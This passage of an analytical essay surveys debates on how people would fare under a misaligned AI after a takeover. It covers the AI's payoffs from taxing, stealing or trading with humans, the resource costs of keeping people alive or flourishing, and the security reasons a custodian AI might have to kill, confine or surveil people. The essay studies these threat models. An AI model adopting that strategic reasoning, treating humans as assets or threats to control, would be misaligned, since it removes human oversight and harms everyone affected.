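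Several contributors to a 2024 discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, thought the two sides disagreed about how an AI would be misaligned. An AI that generalised slightly wrongly from what its trainers wanted probably still has some recognisable concern for people, but there is no reason to expect any from an AI that only behaved well in training and whose goals have nothing to do with what they wanted. Soares and Yudkowsky lean towards expecting unrelated goals, and Christiano towards expecting slightly wrong generalisation.

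Even an AI with nearly the right motives might be bad for people. One contributor argued that human caring is as good as it is because, over thousands of years, those being cared for could object and make the carers change. On this account, a Stone Age human with the power of a superintelligence would probably have made their loved ones miserable. Training gives an AI much less of this correction, so the contributor expected it to care about people the way people care about animals or cultures. This is the best argument that only a narrow range of motives would lead to flourishing, because it gives a reason why an AI's caring would lack something that human caring has. But the AI also learns from the writing of people whose kindness was already shaped by those thousands of years of correction, and it isn't obvious that the AI would have to go through the same process.

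*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) sets out three theoretical frameworks and derives the exact conditions under which an AI with catastrophic values can pass through an imperfect alignment process. The conditions concern both what people value and how accurate the process is. A near miss is therefore not necessarily disastrous, and the mathematics can't settle the matter until someone finds out whether real training meets the conditions.

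Soares was less certain than the phrase "narrow target" suggests. He accepted that if an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. During the exchange, he also moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might warp existing humans instead of killing them.

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case concerns whether an AI would care enough to spare anyone. Once we assume that people are spared, only the AIs that would spare them matter, and the chance of flourishing can depend heavily on how often the weakly kind ones hit the narrow target of caring in the right way. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that half of the AIs that spare humans do so from weak kindness, and that people never flourish under the other half. People would then flourish in 2.5% of the futures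 where they are spared if one weakly kind AI in twenty cares in the right way, and in 25% if one in two does.

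## The view that human welfare would depend on bargaining power

An AI with no kindness might still treat people decently if it wanted something they produced and could get more of it by doing so. How well people lived would then depend on what they could offer, withhold or destroy.

The economist Henry Thompson (2026) models this in four games in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. His AI maximizes paperclip production and puts no weight on human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own and which it can buy or steal. With each new game, Thompson removes something that protects people.

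### When people can punish theft

In the first game, a government can punish an AI that steals, for instance by fining it or capping its electricity. The numbers below are made up, but they follow his ranking of the payoffs.

| | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys the zinc | 60 | 50 |
| AI steals it and humans do nothing | 100 | −40 |
| AI steals it and humans punish the AI | −30 | −20 |

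A threat of punishment protects people only if they would carry it out. The AI would prefer to steal the zinc without being punished. But after a theft, people do better by punishing the AI and taking back the zinc (−20) than by doing nothing (−40). The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If punishing the AI left people at −60, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would foresee that and steal.

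This game describes the world before a takeover, because afterward a custodian could ignore any human government. In the other three games, the AI is too strong for people to punish.

### Competing AIs

Several equally strong AIs now each control a territory, and people can move from one territory to another. If one AI takes all its producers' zinc, some of them leave for a rival's territory, and the AI gets much less zinc from then on. It can avoid this by *skimming*, which means taking little enough that people stay. It never buys zinc, because it can get it for free by skimming.

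People do fairly well in this game, but only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes the rival takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. He also recognises that the AIs might collude. If they agreed to send runaways back, people would be as trapped as they are in his next game.

### A single AI that taxes

In the third game, one AI is dominant and people have nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in what its people produce, because the ruler can take more when they produce more. If the AI takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce much next year, so it may do better by taxing them.

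Suppose people produce 100(1 − *t*) units of zinc a year when the AI takes a share *t*. The AI gets *t* times that amount, or 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| AI's share | Output | AI gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |

The AI gets the most by taking 50% of what people produce. At that rate, people produce half as much and keep half of it, so they have a quarter of what they would have had if the AI had taken nothing.

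The AI could also seize a whole year's output once and live with the consequences. Call what it gets in that year *S*, what it gets in each later year *s*, and what it gets each year from taxing *T*. Let *δ* be how much it values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) to the AI, and seizing everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good when

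*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

In the example, *S* is 50 and *T* is 25. If output would fall to 5 units a year after the seizure, and the AI would take all of it, the AI taxes when *δ* is at least 25/45, or about 0.56. The same condition determines whether a competing AI skims or steals.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make seizure more attractive. He also suggests the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share, because people who trust the limit would produce more.

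The 50% figure depends entirely on the assumption about how people respond to the tax. If they kept producing 100 units until the AI's share passed 90%, the AI would take 90%. People with no other way to feed themselves might well keep working under such a tax, so the AI's interest in their output guarantees only that they retain enough to keep producing.

### An AI that has to pay in advance

The last AI Thompson considers gets only one chance to take zinc from people, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the zinc. It therefore has no reason to protect future output, but it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet.

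In this version of the game, people move first. If they build up a large stock of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need to live on, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for more zinc. It pays if buying zinc for later delivery is worth at least as much to it as ignoring them. For example, if buying zinc for immediate delivery is worth 60 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 45, it pays in advance when it values later zinc at least three quarters as much as zinc delivered now. A less patient AI ignores people, and they stay poor. Thompson adapts this game from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

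By Thompson's own payoffs, people who sell on credit do as well as in ordinary trade and better than under the AI that taxes them, though he calls selling on credit his bleakest scenario. They do well because they can refuse to work and the AI has no way to make them, whereas a real custodian could coerce them by threatening their children.

He concludes that the AI would confiscate everything only if people cannot credibly punish it, they cannot leave, and it is impatient. Under a single custodian, the first two conditions already hold, so people's only protection is the AI's patience. That would keep them from losing everything, but it would not ensure that they flourish.

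### Which of the five goods would pay for themselves

An AI that depends on human output has a reason not to interfere with whatever increases that output. Thompson applies this reasoning even to slavery, where he expects the AI to provide food, healthcare and education if they make people more productive.

By that standard, community does fairly well, because people who work in teams, train apprentices and have families to support probably produce more than people in separate cells. Meaningful activity does well when it is useful work or puts people in a better mood for work. Spending ten years on a novel that nobody reads does badly, because the AI loses the zinc the writer would have produced in that time.

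Freedom of movement would survive in part. Output rises when miners can go where the ore is, but it falls when they can leave altogether, which is one reason lords tied serfs to the land. An AI that needed workers for generations would also need them to have children, though the number that suited it might not suit the parents. Privacy would be protected least, because it adds little to output and lets people hide zinc.

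### If the AI does not need people

All of this assumes that human work would be valuable to the AI. Thompson thinks it would be because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that a stronger party can gain from trade even if it is better at everything. An AI might be better than people at making zinc, but if its computing power is worth more when used for interstellar engineering, it does best to leave the zinc to them.

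Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it would keep humans alive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he gives an example of two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. On its own, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If the first makes extra buns and trades them for hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. Both gain, but the calculation assumes that the workers stay alive. Real workers need food, land and sunlight, which the AI could put to other uses. If a hectare of farmland supports a miner who digs 10 units of zinc, and machines powered by solar panels on the same hectare could dig 1,000, the AI gets more zinc by replacing the miner.

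*On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise points out that the principle doesn't guarantee enough jobs or wages high enough to live on. Horses are the usual precedent. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. Some surviving horses were still useful, and others belonged to people who loved them.

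*We don't trade with ants* (2023), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, offers a more hopeful comparison. Grace argues that people would gladly trade with ants if they could. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, a service nobody can get by stealing from ants. The obstacle is that people can't tell ants what they want, but an AI could tell people what it wants. She thinks humans might remain useful in some niches for a while after AI becomes very powerful. But she concedes that AI systems will probably do everything humans do at some point, whereas ants can still do many things that people can't.

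Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much people could get from an AI that doesn't care about them. If the AI could produce 70% of its output without people, it would give them at most 30% of the resources, because their help is worth only the other 30% of output. That share could be plenty. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Trade could then maintain that standard of living until the AI could produce 90% of its output alone, at the latest.

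People might also get much less than the most an AI would be willing to pay, because an AI with enough bargaining power would pay only enough to keep them working. Competition between AIs would push the payment towards that maximum, but the maximum would fall to zero once no AI needed people. Thompson's second game would then no longer protect them, even if they could still move wherever they liked.

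People would also compete with each other. Mohseni finds that if the AI can buy the same thing from any of several groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. This is a problem for Thompson's last game, which requires people to withhold their output together. It also means a few people who controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of computer chips, could live very well while everyone else did badly.

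Thompson's model is therefore most useful for a transitional period, when an AI has taken control but can't yet run the mines alone. Even then, his games don't account for the fact that patience, which gives an AI more reason to look after its workers, also gives it more reason to invest in machines that will replace them.

After that period, people could probably hope for nothing better from an AI without any kindness than to be left alone, as when the AI ignores them in the last game. Mohseni agrees that they would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But an AI could make them poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to cause less damage, say by polluting less, though they would still need something it wanted.

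### Negotiated settlements

People with nothing to sell might still be able to make trouble, and an AI might offer them a deal to avoid it. Matthew Barnett expects AIs that don't share human values to seek legal rights and trade with people instead of overthrowing human institutions by force (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Effective Altruism Forum). In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that AIs with legal rights might openly negotiate for what they want and would have less reason to deceive anyone.

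A participant in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gave the usual economic reason for expecting a deal. War is generally riskier and more wasteful than trade, so rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate should prefer to trade, however different their goals are. The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, so that both sides would lose a long series of small, profitable exchanges if they fought.

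Goldstein is less confident in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he argues that two common causes of war are especially likely between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. People have trouble measuring how capable an AI is, and neither side can easily trust the other's promises when the balance of power is changing quickly. An AI that expects to be far stronger in ten years would have little reason by then to keep to today's terms.

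Even a settlement that held could leave people worse off than they are today. Each side will accept any deal that is better for it than no deal, and for people the alternative may be losing a war. Mohseni shows that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them will give them at most what it would lose by fighting them. If they could destroy 1% of its output before they lost, it would give them up to 1% of the resources for peace. If they need 10% to live as well as they did before AI, the best deal available makes them poorer, even though both sides are right to sign it. If the AI's economy later grows a hundredfold and people can do no more damage than before, the most it would give them falls to 0.01% of the resources.

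Growth also helps people, because better technology lets them live well on less. Barnett has argued that people who only want to consume things take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this, but adds that people who also value being able to correct the AI would need it to care about them at least somewhat. An AI with unlimited goals can also always find another use for the land people live on.

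### Payment by someone else

People with no bargaining power might still benefit from another party's. A distant civilisation that wants humans to exist might offer the AI something in exchange for keeping them alive, either when the two meet or through acausal trade, which requires no contact. In an acausal trade, the civilisation would do something in its own region that the AI wants, predicting that the AI will spare the humans in return.

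Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that trade with aliens could give a misaligned AI a reason to spare people, even if only a tiny fraction of alien civilisations spent a meaningful part of their resources on it. He thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about human survival, but less obvious that the AI would care about what they offered in return. A reader replied that ordinary kindness in aliens wouldn't be enough, because they would have to mourn humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The reader put the chance that such trade would give the AI a reason to spare people at 5 to 10%.

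The terms would then depend on what the buyer wants. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth. If the buyer asks only that humans exist, the AI would have strong reason to choose uploads because they take fewer resources. A buyer who wants people to live well could ask for towns, coastlines and no surveillance, and the extra resources would be trivial for a civilisation that trades galaxies.

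In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what they call the most plausible story they know in which humanity gets to keep living. The AI keeps records of the humans who once lived. Far out in space, it meets aliens with their own superintelligence, who buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes in an "alien zoo". An AI planning such a sale would need only the records, so it would not have to keep anyone alive in the meantime.

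A buyer could also want people to suffer. Greenblatt says someone might pay an AI to carry out a threat against humans, which he thinks would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He considers this unlikely because it is unclear why anyone would care about hurting a powerless group. But an AI that treats people however the highest bidder wants would have no reason of its own to refuse.

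## How much more flourishing costs than subsistence

A custodian that keeps people alive, whether out of kindness or in exchange for something, is more likely to let them live well if doing so takes few extra resources. Rough figures for energy, space and time suggest that it would take few. Giving people the Earth itself would take far more resources than anything else a custodian could do for them.

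### From one body to a whole planet

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8.3 billion people use about 830 billion watts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so keeping every living person alive takes at least 2 parts per quadrillion (10¹⁵) of its output. The real figure would be higher because crops turn only around 1% of the light that falls on them into food, which means a person fed from a field needs closer to 10,000 watts of sunlight. An AI could presumably produce food more efficiently than crops do.

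*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) calculates that giving everyone in 2050 a decent material standard of living would take at least 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or a steady 485 watts. That covers 15 square metres of home per person, 50 litres of water a day, heating, a fridge, schools, hospitals, four kilograms of new clothes a year, a phone for everyone over ten, a laptop for each household of four, and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. It doesn't include the energy in food.

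The 2020 figure assumes the best available technology and very little waste. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag, 2025) puts the average at 22 gigajoules with current technology, compared with average use of 55 worldwide and over 200 in the United States. *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* (Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2026) finds that the 100 million people who use the most energy each use more than 300 gigajoules a year, or close to 10 kilowatts. So 10 kilowatts each would be a lavish allowance. A 1970s plan for a space colony, in the archive of the National Space Society, assumed the same amount of electrical power per resident, five times what the average American used at the time.

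An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), but it would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky calculates the size of the gap in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is 150 million kilometres, so the planet catches (6,400 ÷ 300 million)² of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

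| | Power per person | Parts per quadrillion of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies alone, with no losses | 100 W | 2.2 |
| Decent living, best technology | 485 W | 11 |
| Decent living, current technology | 700 W | 15 |
| World average today | 1,700 W | 38 |
| Rich provision | 10,000 W | 220 |
| Earth keeps its sunlight | 21 million W | 450,000 |

Providing richly for people takes 100 times as much energy as sustaining their bare metabolism, and leaving Earth its sunlight takes about 2,000 times as much again. An AI that had already left Earth its sunlight could let everyone live on 10 kilowatts each, using about a two-thousandth of that light. An AI that kept people in a shelter could make them comfortable with very little energy, but if it placed no value on their comfort, it would still save 99% of that energy by meeting only their metabolic needs.

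Energy use is also a poor measure of how well people live. The town with a camera in every room could use as much power as the town where people build boats. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues take their list of goods from Rao and Min (2018), who stress that these goods help people live well but are by no means sufficient. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also cite evidence that outcomes such as life expectancy hardly improve once a country uses more than 100 to 150 gigajoules per person, including energy lost in power stations and refineries.

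### Room to live in

In 1975, a NASA summer study designed a space settlement for 10,000 people. One of its appendices, the National Space Society's *Parameters of Habitability*, allows each person 67 square metres of ground and 1,740 cubic metres of habitable volume. Experts advising NASA on a mission to Mars recommended 25 cubic metres per person as the least a crew could accept. A single cube housing everyone alive would be about 6 kilometres on each side by the Mars standard and about 24 kilometres by the settlement standard. At 67 square metres each, everyone would fit into an area the size of France.

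Parks need far more of the extra room than community buildings do. The National Space Society's *Space Requirements of Various Community Activities*, another appendix, allots 1.5 square metres per person to churches, halls and theatres, about one more to restaurants and other entertainment, and 10 to parks. The planners wanted 50 metres of headroom above the parks so that they would feel open, which comes to 500 cubic metres per person, more than three times the volume of a home.

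The materials are modest too. By the NASA study's figures, an aluminium cylinder that could hold 800,000 people would weigh 42.3 million tonnes, or about 53 tonnes per resident. Building enough cylinders for 8.3 billion people would take as much aluminium as a solid ball 7 kilometres across, not counting soil, air or radiation shielding.

These standards come from town planners and building codes, and it isn't clear that people could live well by them for a lifetime. Bock, Lambrou and Simon, who drew on the settlement study for their own estimates, noted that there were no real data on remote, modern civilian habitats occupied for more than a year. A town of 10,000 built to the 1975 standard would also be small enough to walk across in ten minutes, and its residents would have nowhere else to go unless the custodian linked it to other towns. But giving everyone a hundred times as much room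 would only increase the ball of aluminium to about 30 kilometres across, the size of an ordinary asteroid.

### Why delay may cost more than energy

A custodian could eventually use many stars besides the Sun. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies if it travelled at close to the speed of light. The combined output of those galaxies is about 10²⁰ times the Sun's. At about 58% of the speed of light, the civilisation could reach only four billion galaxies, the number Nesov uses.

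Ord estimates that the accelerating expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. An AI that gave up the whole Sun forever would lose about as much as if it started expanding into space two milliseconds late. So for an AI that wants galaxies, the energy people use and the sunlight Earth receives hardly matter compared with any delay that protecting people causes to its expansion.

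Keeping Earth's climate liveable would probably delay the AI, because industry gives off heat. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figure. If an AI increased that a thousandfold using fusion power on Earth, the extra heat would be roughly a tenth of what the planet absorbs from the Sun, and it would warm the surface by six or seven degrees before any feedbacks. An AI in a hurry would keep building anyway, but one that wanted the climate to stay liveable would have to move its industry into space earlier, with fewer machines. If its machines double in number every two weeks and it leaves with a quarter as many as it could have had, everything it does afterwards happens two doublings, or four weeks, late.

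Christiano, in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. He thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation is both a bigger threat to people than a Dyson sphere and a more plausible one. He estimates that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Ord's figures turn those fractions into time:

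| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| Just under 2 days | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion |

So a month's delay falls well within Christiano's range. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would cause a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He ranks keeping living bodies in a shelter between uploading people, which he estimates would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and preserving the Earth, which would take under a billionth. The energy involved is so small on this scale that his ranking makes most sense as a ranking of delays. The energy figures follow the same order, with preserving the Earth the highest.

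Soares points out that an AI could also burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls that a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that he hasn't checked the calculation for years. Even if burning it all saved the AI ten days, the gain would be about one part in 180 billion. Christiano calls this a rounding error compared with the month.

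Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. Waiting a year would be worth it if the delay made spacecraft even one part in five billion faster, or improved the chance of success by as much. A patient AI might therefore pause to improve its designs anyway, and protecting people during the pause would add no delay. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the model is wrong, the loss from waiting might be even smaller, depending on the error.

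### The first few years

Everything above assumes that the AI already has the Sun, or at least a large industry in space. On the day it takes over, it has only the 12 trillion watts that humans had. Keeping 8.3 billion bodies alive takes about 7% of that power, and providing decent living standards takes about a third. Giving everyone 10 kilowatts would take seven times the total.

Good living conditions would therefore take a large share of the AI's power at the start and very little later. If its power supply doubled ten times, providing richly for everyone would take less than 1% of it. The least patient custodians, and perhaps those that merely wanted to save resources, might house people badly in the early years and plan to improve conditions later. Whether they did would depend on their motives, because an AI that only wanted people alive would have no reason to improve conditions they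 had already survived.

Flourishing takes more resources than subsistence, which is the best resource-based reason to fear bare subsistence, mostly for the people alive at the takeover. This reason is weaker than it looks because humans already have houses, farms and hospitals, and an AI could leave most of these in place more easily than it could build eight billion prison cells. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), which maps 96 studies, also finds that providing basic resources for everyone would take much less energy than people now use on consumption above that level.

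### What each of the five goods costs

A custodian gives up more than energy and matter. Some goods make people a greater risk to it, some take up more resources over time, and privacy deprives it of information.

| | Matter and energy | Growth over time | Security cost | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Slightly less than none | None | Some | None |
| Freedom of movement | Small in a habitat, large if it includes a living Earth | None | Some | Little |
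| Meaningful activity | Small for nearly everything | Some, for ambitious projects | High for a few activities | None |
| Reproduction | Small at first | Large | Little at first | None |
| Privacy | None | None | Some | The main cost |

Community slightly reduces the resources needed because people who live together share things. In the decent-living model, cutting the average household from four people to three increases the floor space, appliances and heating needed per person. Solitary cells would presumably require more of everything. If a custodian isolated people, it would probably do so to keep friends from making plans together.

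In the same model, travel takes about 3 gigajoules per person a year, or 95 watts, which is about as much as a person's body uses. That is enough for trips within whatever territory people have. But if freedom of movement means being able to walk to a real coast, the custodian also has to preserve the coast, and the energy required jumps from the second-lowest rows of the energy table to the last row.

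Most meaningful activities, such as singing in a choir or gardening, take very few resources. A few people would want to build cathedrals or particle accelerators, and the AI might have to ration those. AI research is the obvious activity to ban because, as Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

One more child needs no more than anyone else, but a population that never stopped growing would eventually outgrow any fixed share of resources. Privacy uses no physical resources and saves the custodian the effort of watching people, but the custodian loses early warning of plots and whatever it would have learned from people's private lives. An AI that kept humans for the data they produce might lose more by granting privacy than by granting any of the other four.

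So only two of the goods could take up a large share of resources: movement, if it requires the Earth, and reproduction, if nothing limits it. If a well-resourced custodian denied people friends or privacy, a shortage of energy would be very unlikely to be the reason.

### The billionaire's $77

None of this shows that an AI would provide the resources. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big* by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion at the time. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because they ask. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because his fortune could buy only about 2.2 billion things at $77 each, and far more things than that cost $77.

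On the same scale, letting everyone live at 10 kilowatts would cost Arnault about four cents, and keeping their bodies alive would cost less than a twentieth of a cent. Measured against the whole reachable universe, a month's delay would cost him just under $3.

Christiano points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about, which suggests an answer to the Arnault example. A trillionth of Arnault's fortune is 17 cents, and he almost certainly spends more than that on something he only slightly likes. His refusal to pay a stranger $77 shows that he doesn't care about that stranger's request, but not whether an AI would care about the civilisation that made it.

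Yudkowsky would accept some of this. He was arguing against the view that the solar system's size would protect Earth from an AI with no interest in humans, and he is right that it wouldn't. He says Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. He gives the 100-watt figure himself and says that a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth could keep everyone's body running, if something wanted that. He and Christiano agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how likely an AI is to want to provide for humans.

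If an AI cares about humans at all, the amount it must give up for them still matters, because even a very weak wish is enough to justify a very small sacrifice. This helps people more with flourishing than with survival. Suppose an AI has already given up the equivalent of $77 so that humans can keep the Earth. Even the faintest concern for their lives would be enough for it to add another four cents. But it would need some such concern, and it could have given up the $77 because it likes forests.

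### When a month matters

A delay of one part in 60 billion is negligible only to an AI that values distant galaxies in the far future nearly as much as resources today. An AI that values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait loses almost 0.9% of all it hopes to get from a month's delay, about 500 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI loses. An AI that is only weakly kind to humans would rarely accept that loss for their sake.

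Greenblatt worries about this kind of impatience but points out that impatient AIs are less likely to be in charge. Most of the benefits of a takeover come later, so these AIs have less to gain from one and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

A month's delay could also matter if AIs are racing each other. Suppose there are two equally strong AIs whose industries double every two weeks, and one pauses its growth for four weeks to protect the Earth's climate. When it starts again, its rival is four times its size. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their strength, the AI that waited gets 20% instead of 50%. If both had agreed to wait, they would have lost one part in 60 billion between them. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because a single AI could gain a great deal by going a few days faster,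 even though the AIs as a group would gain little.

Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would quickly get too far ahead for the others to compete. Rival AIs might also be better than human governments at making lasting agreements, and each would have an obvious reason not to waste resources on a fight. A race for resources would therefore threaten people only if the AIs were evenly matched and still couldn't reach an agreement.

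Even then, the Earth would be at much greater risk than the five goods that people could have inside a shelter. Protecting the climate means holding back a growing industry when speed matters most, while letting people in a shelter choose their neighbours and close their doors would hardly slow the AI down.

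## Whether security would limit human freedom more than cost

Privacy uses no energy, but it lets people plan in secret. A custodian AI would have most reason to fear a plan to build a second AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them. The new AI might have a chance against the custodian even if people alone had none. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the same reason for calling humans a potential competitor to any superintelligence. People could also help an existing rival. If several AIs shared power uneasily, one might recruit people to spy on another or sabotage its power stations.

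Even a tiny risk of this kind can matter more to an AI than the resources people use. For a patient AI that wants as much of the reachable universe as it can get, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as giving up a billionth of it for certain. That is about 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay to keep the Earth liveable. The energy for people's food and houses is negligible compared with either loss. Security concerns would therefore limit human freedom more than the resources people use, unless the custodian could easily remove almost all of the added risk. Soares and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, disagree about how hard that would be.

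### Whether guarding people is cheap

In a footnote to his essay, Soares writes that disassembling people for spare parts sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt at a competing superintelligence, especially as they would try to subvert the monitoring. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. A custodian that spares people has not followed this advice, but the argument still gives it a reason to confine them, because locking people in cells is also easier than watching them roam.

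Shulman replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with keeping that person's body running, and even fewer compared with a trillionth of what the AI has. The guards could also do other work, such as running the habitat where people live.

The arithmetic supports him once the AI is rich. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AIs became that efficient, five guards as clever as people would together use 100 watts, the same as the body of the person they guarded, and a trillionth of the Sun's output would power about 2,300 such guards for every person alive. In the same discussion, Christiano similarly estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity.

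Soares, though, was worried less about energy than about clever people working to defeat the monitoring. Shulman answers that the guards would be copies of the "impregnable" systems the AI's society uses everywhere else. This is persuasive if the custodian is a group of AIs that don't fully trust each other, because they would need defences against minds far more capable than humans anyway. It is less so if the custodian is a single AI whose copies share the same goals, since it might not otherwise need such guards.

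Soares and Shulman could both be right, because killing people may be easier than monitoring them even if monitoring takes few resources. An indifferent AI would do whatever is easiest. But an AI kind enough to give up a billionth of everything for human freedom would let people be free as long as its guards kept the added risk below one in a billion.

### What people would need to build a rival

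Preventing humans from building a rival AI is easier if it takes conspicuous equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for human governments that suggests what an AI custodian might forbid. The treaty would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about four years to reach the upper limit if each managed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

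Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce these limits because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors could trace shipments, look for unusual power use and listen to whistleblowers. A custodian could enforce the limits more easily, since it could take over the chip factories. Most people would hardly notice such limits, because their work and hobbies don't require 16 H100s.

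Limits on chips might not be enough, because better algorithms allow a more capable AI to be trained with the same number of operations. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that advances frontier AI or could defeat the monitoring. General intelligence can also run on 20 watts, as it does in human brains. A custodian could never be sure that its limit on hardware was low enough, so it would also have to restrict ideas or watch people, unless it was strong enough not to worry about a small rival.

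### A custodian that has only just won

Just after a takeover, people would still have chips, weapons and thousands of experts who know how to train AIs, and the custodian might have few machines to spare for guarding them. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so running one for each of 8.3 billion people would take nearly 6 trillion watts, a large share of all the power humanity uses. It would also take far more chips than exist. The custodian could not yet give each person the several guards Shulman describes.

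Christiano thinks a weak AI might struggle to make sure people weren't a threat without killing them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that an AI without total dominance might be more likely to keep power if it killed most people, although sparing them could help it keep human allies for a while. If it spared them, it would have good reason to seize computer chips, cut long-distance communications and stop people travelling. It might also detain experts, which would take far fewer guards than detaining everyone.

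This dangerous period could last a long time. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes AIs that are somewhat smarter than people but refuse to build a superintelligence until they know how to align it, and they might hold off for decades. Meanwhile, they would have no overwhelming advantage over humanity and no safe way to gain one quickly, and a reckless human project could build something dangerous to everyone. Those AIs would have an unusually good reason to police human research, and many people might agree with them.

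A custodian with overwhelming strength faces much less danger from rivals. Nesov expects superintelligences to reach technological maturity, the point where no better technology is left to find. A rival could then match the custodian's technology but not surpass it, so it would need comparable resources to win. An AI running secretly on a few chips could not defeat a custodian that had the energy output of a star.

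### Which freedoms a keeper would restrict

| | Just after the takeover | With overwhelming strength |
|---|---|---|
| Community | No large or secret organisations; perhaps forced moves between towns | Almost no limits |
| Freedom of movement | Curfews and closed towns | Closed zones around sensitive sites |
| Meaningful activity | No AI research or chip-making, and close supervision of related sciences | Perhaps only a ban on large AI projects |
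| Reproduction | Few limits | Few limits |
| Privacy | None wherever the keeper can put a camera or microphone | Little need to watch homes, but little reason to stop |

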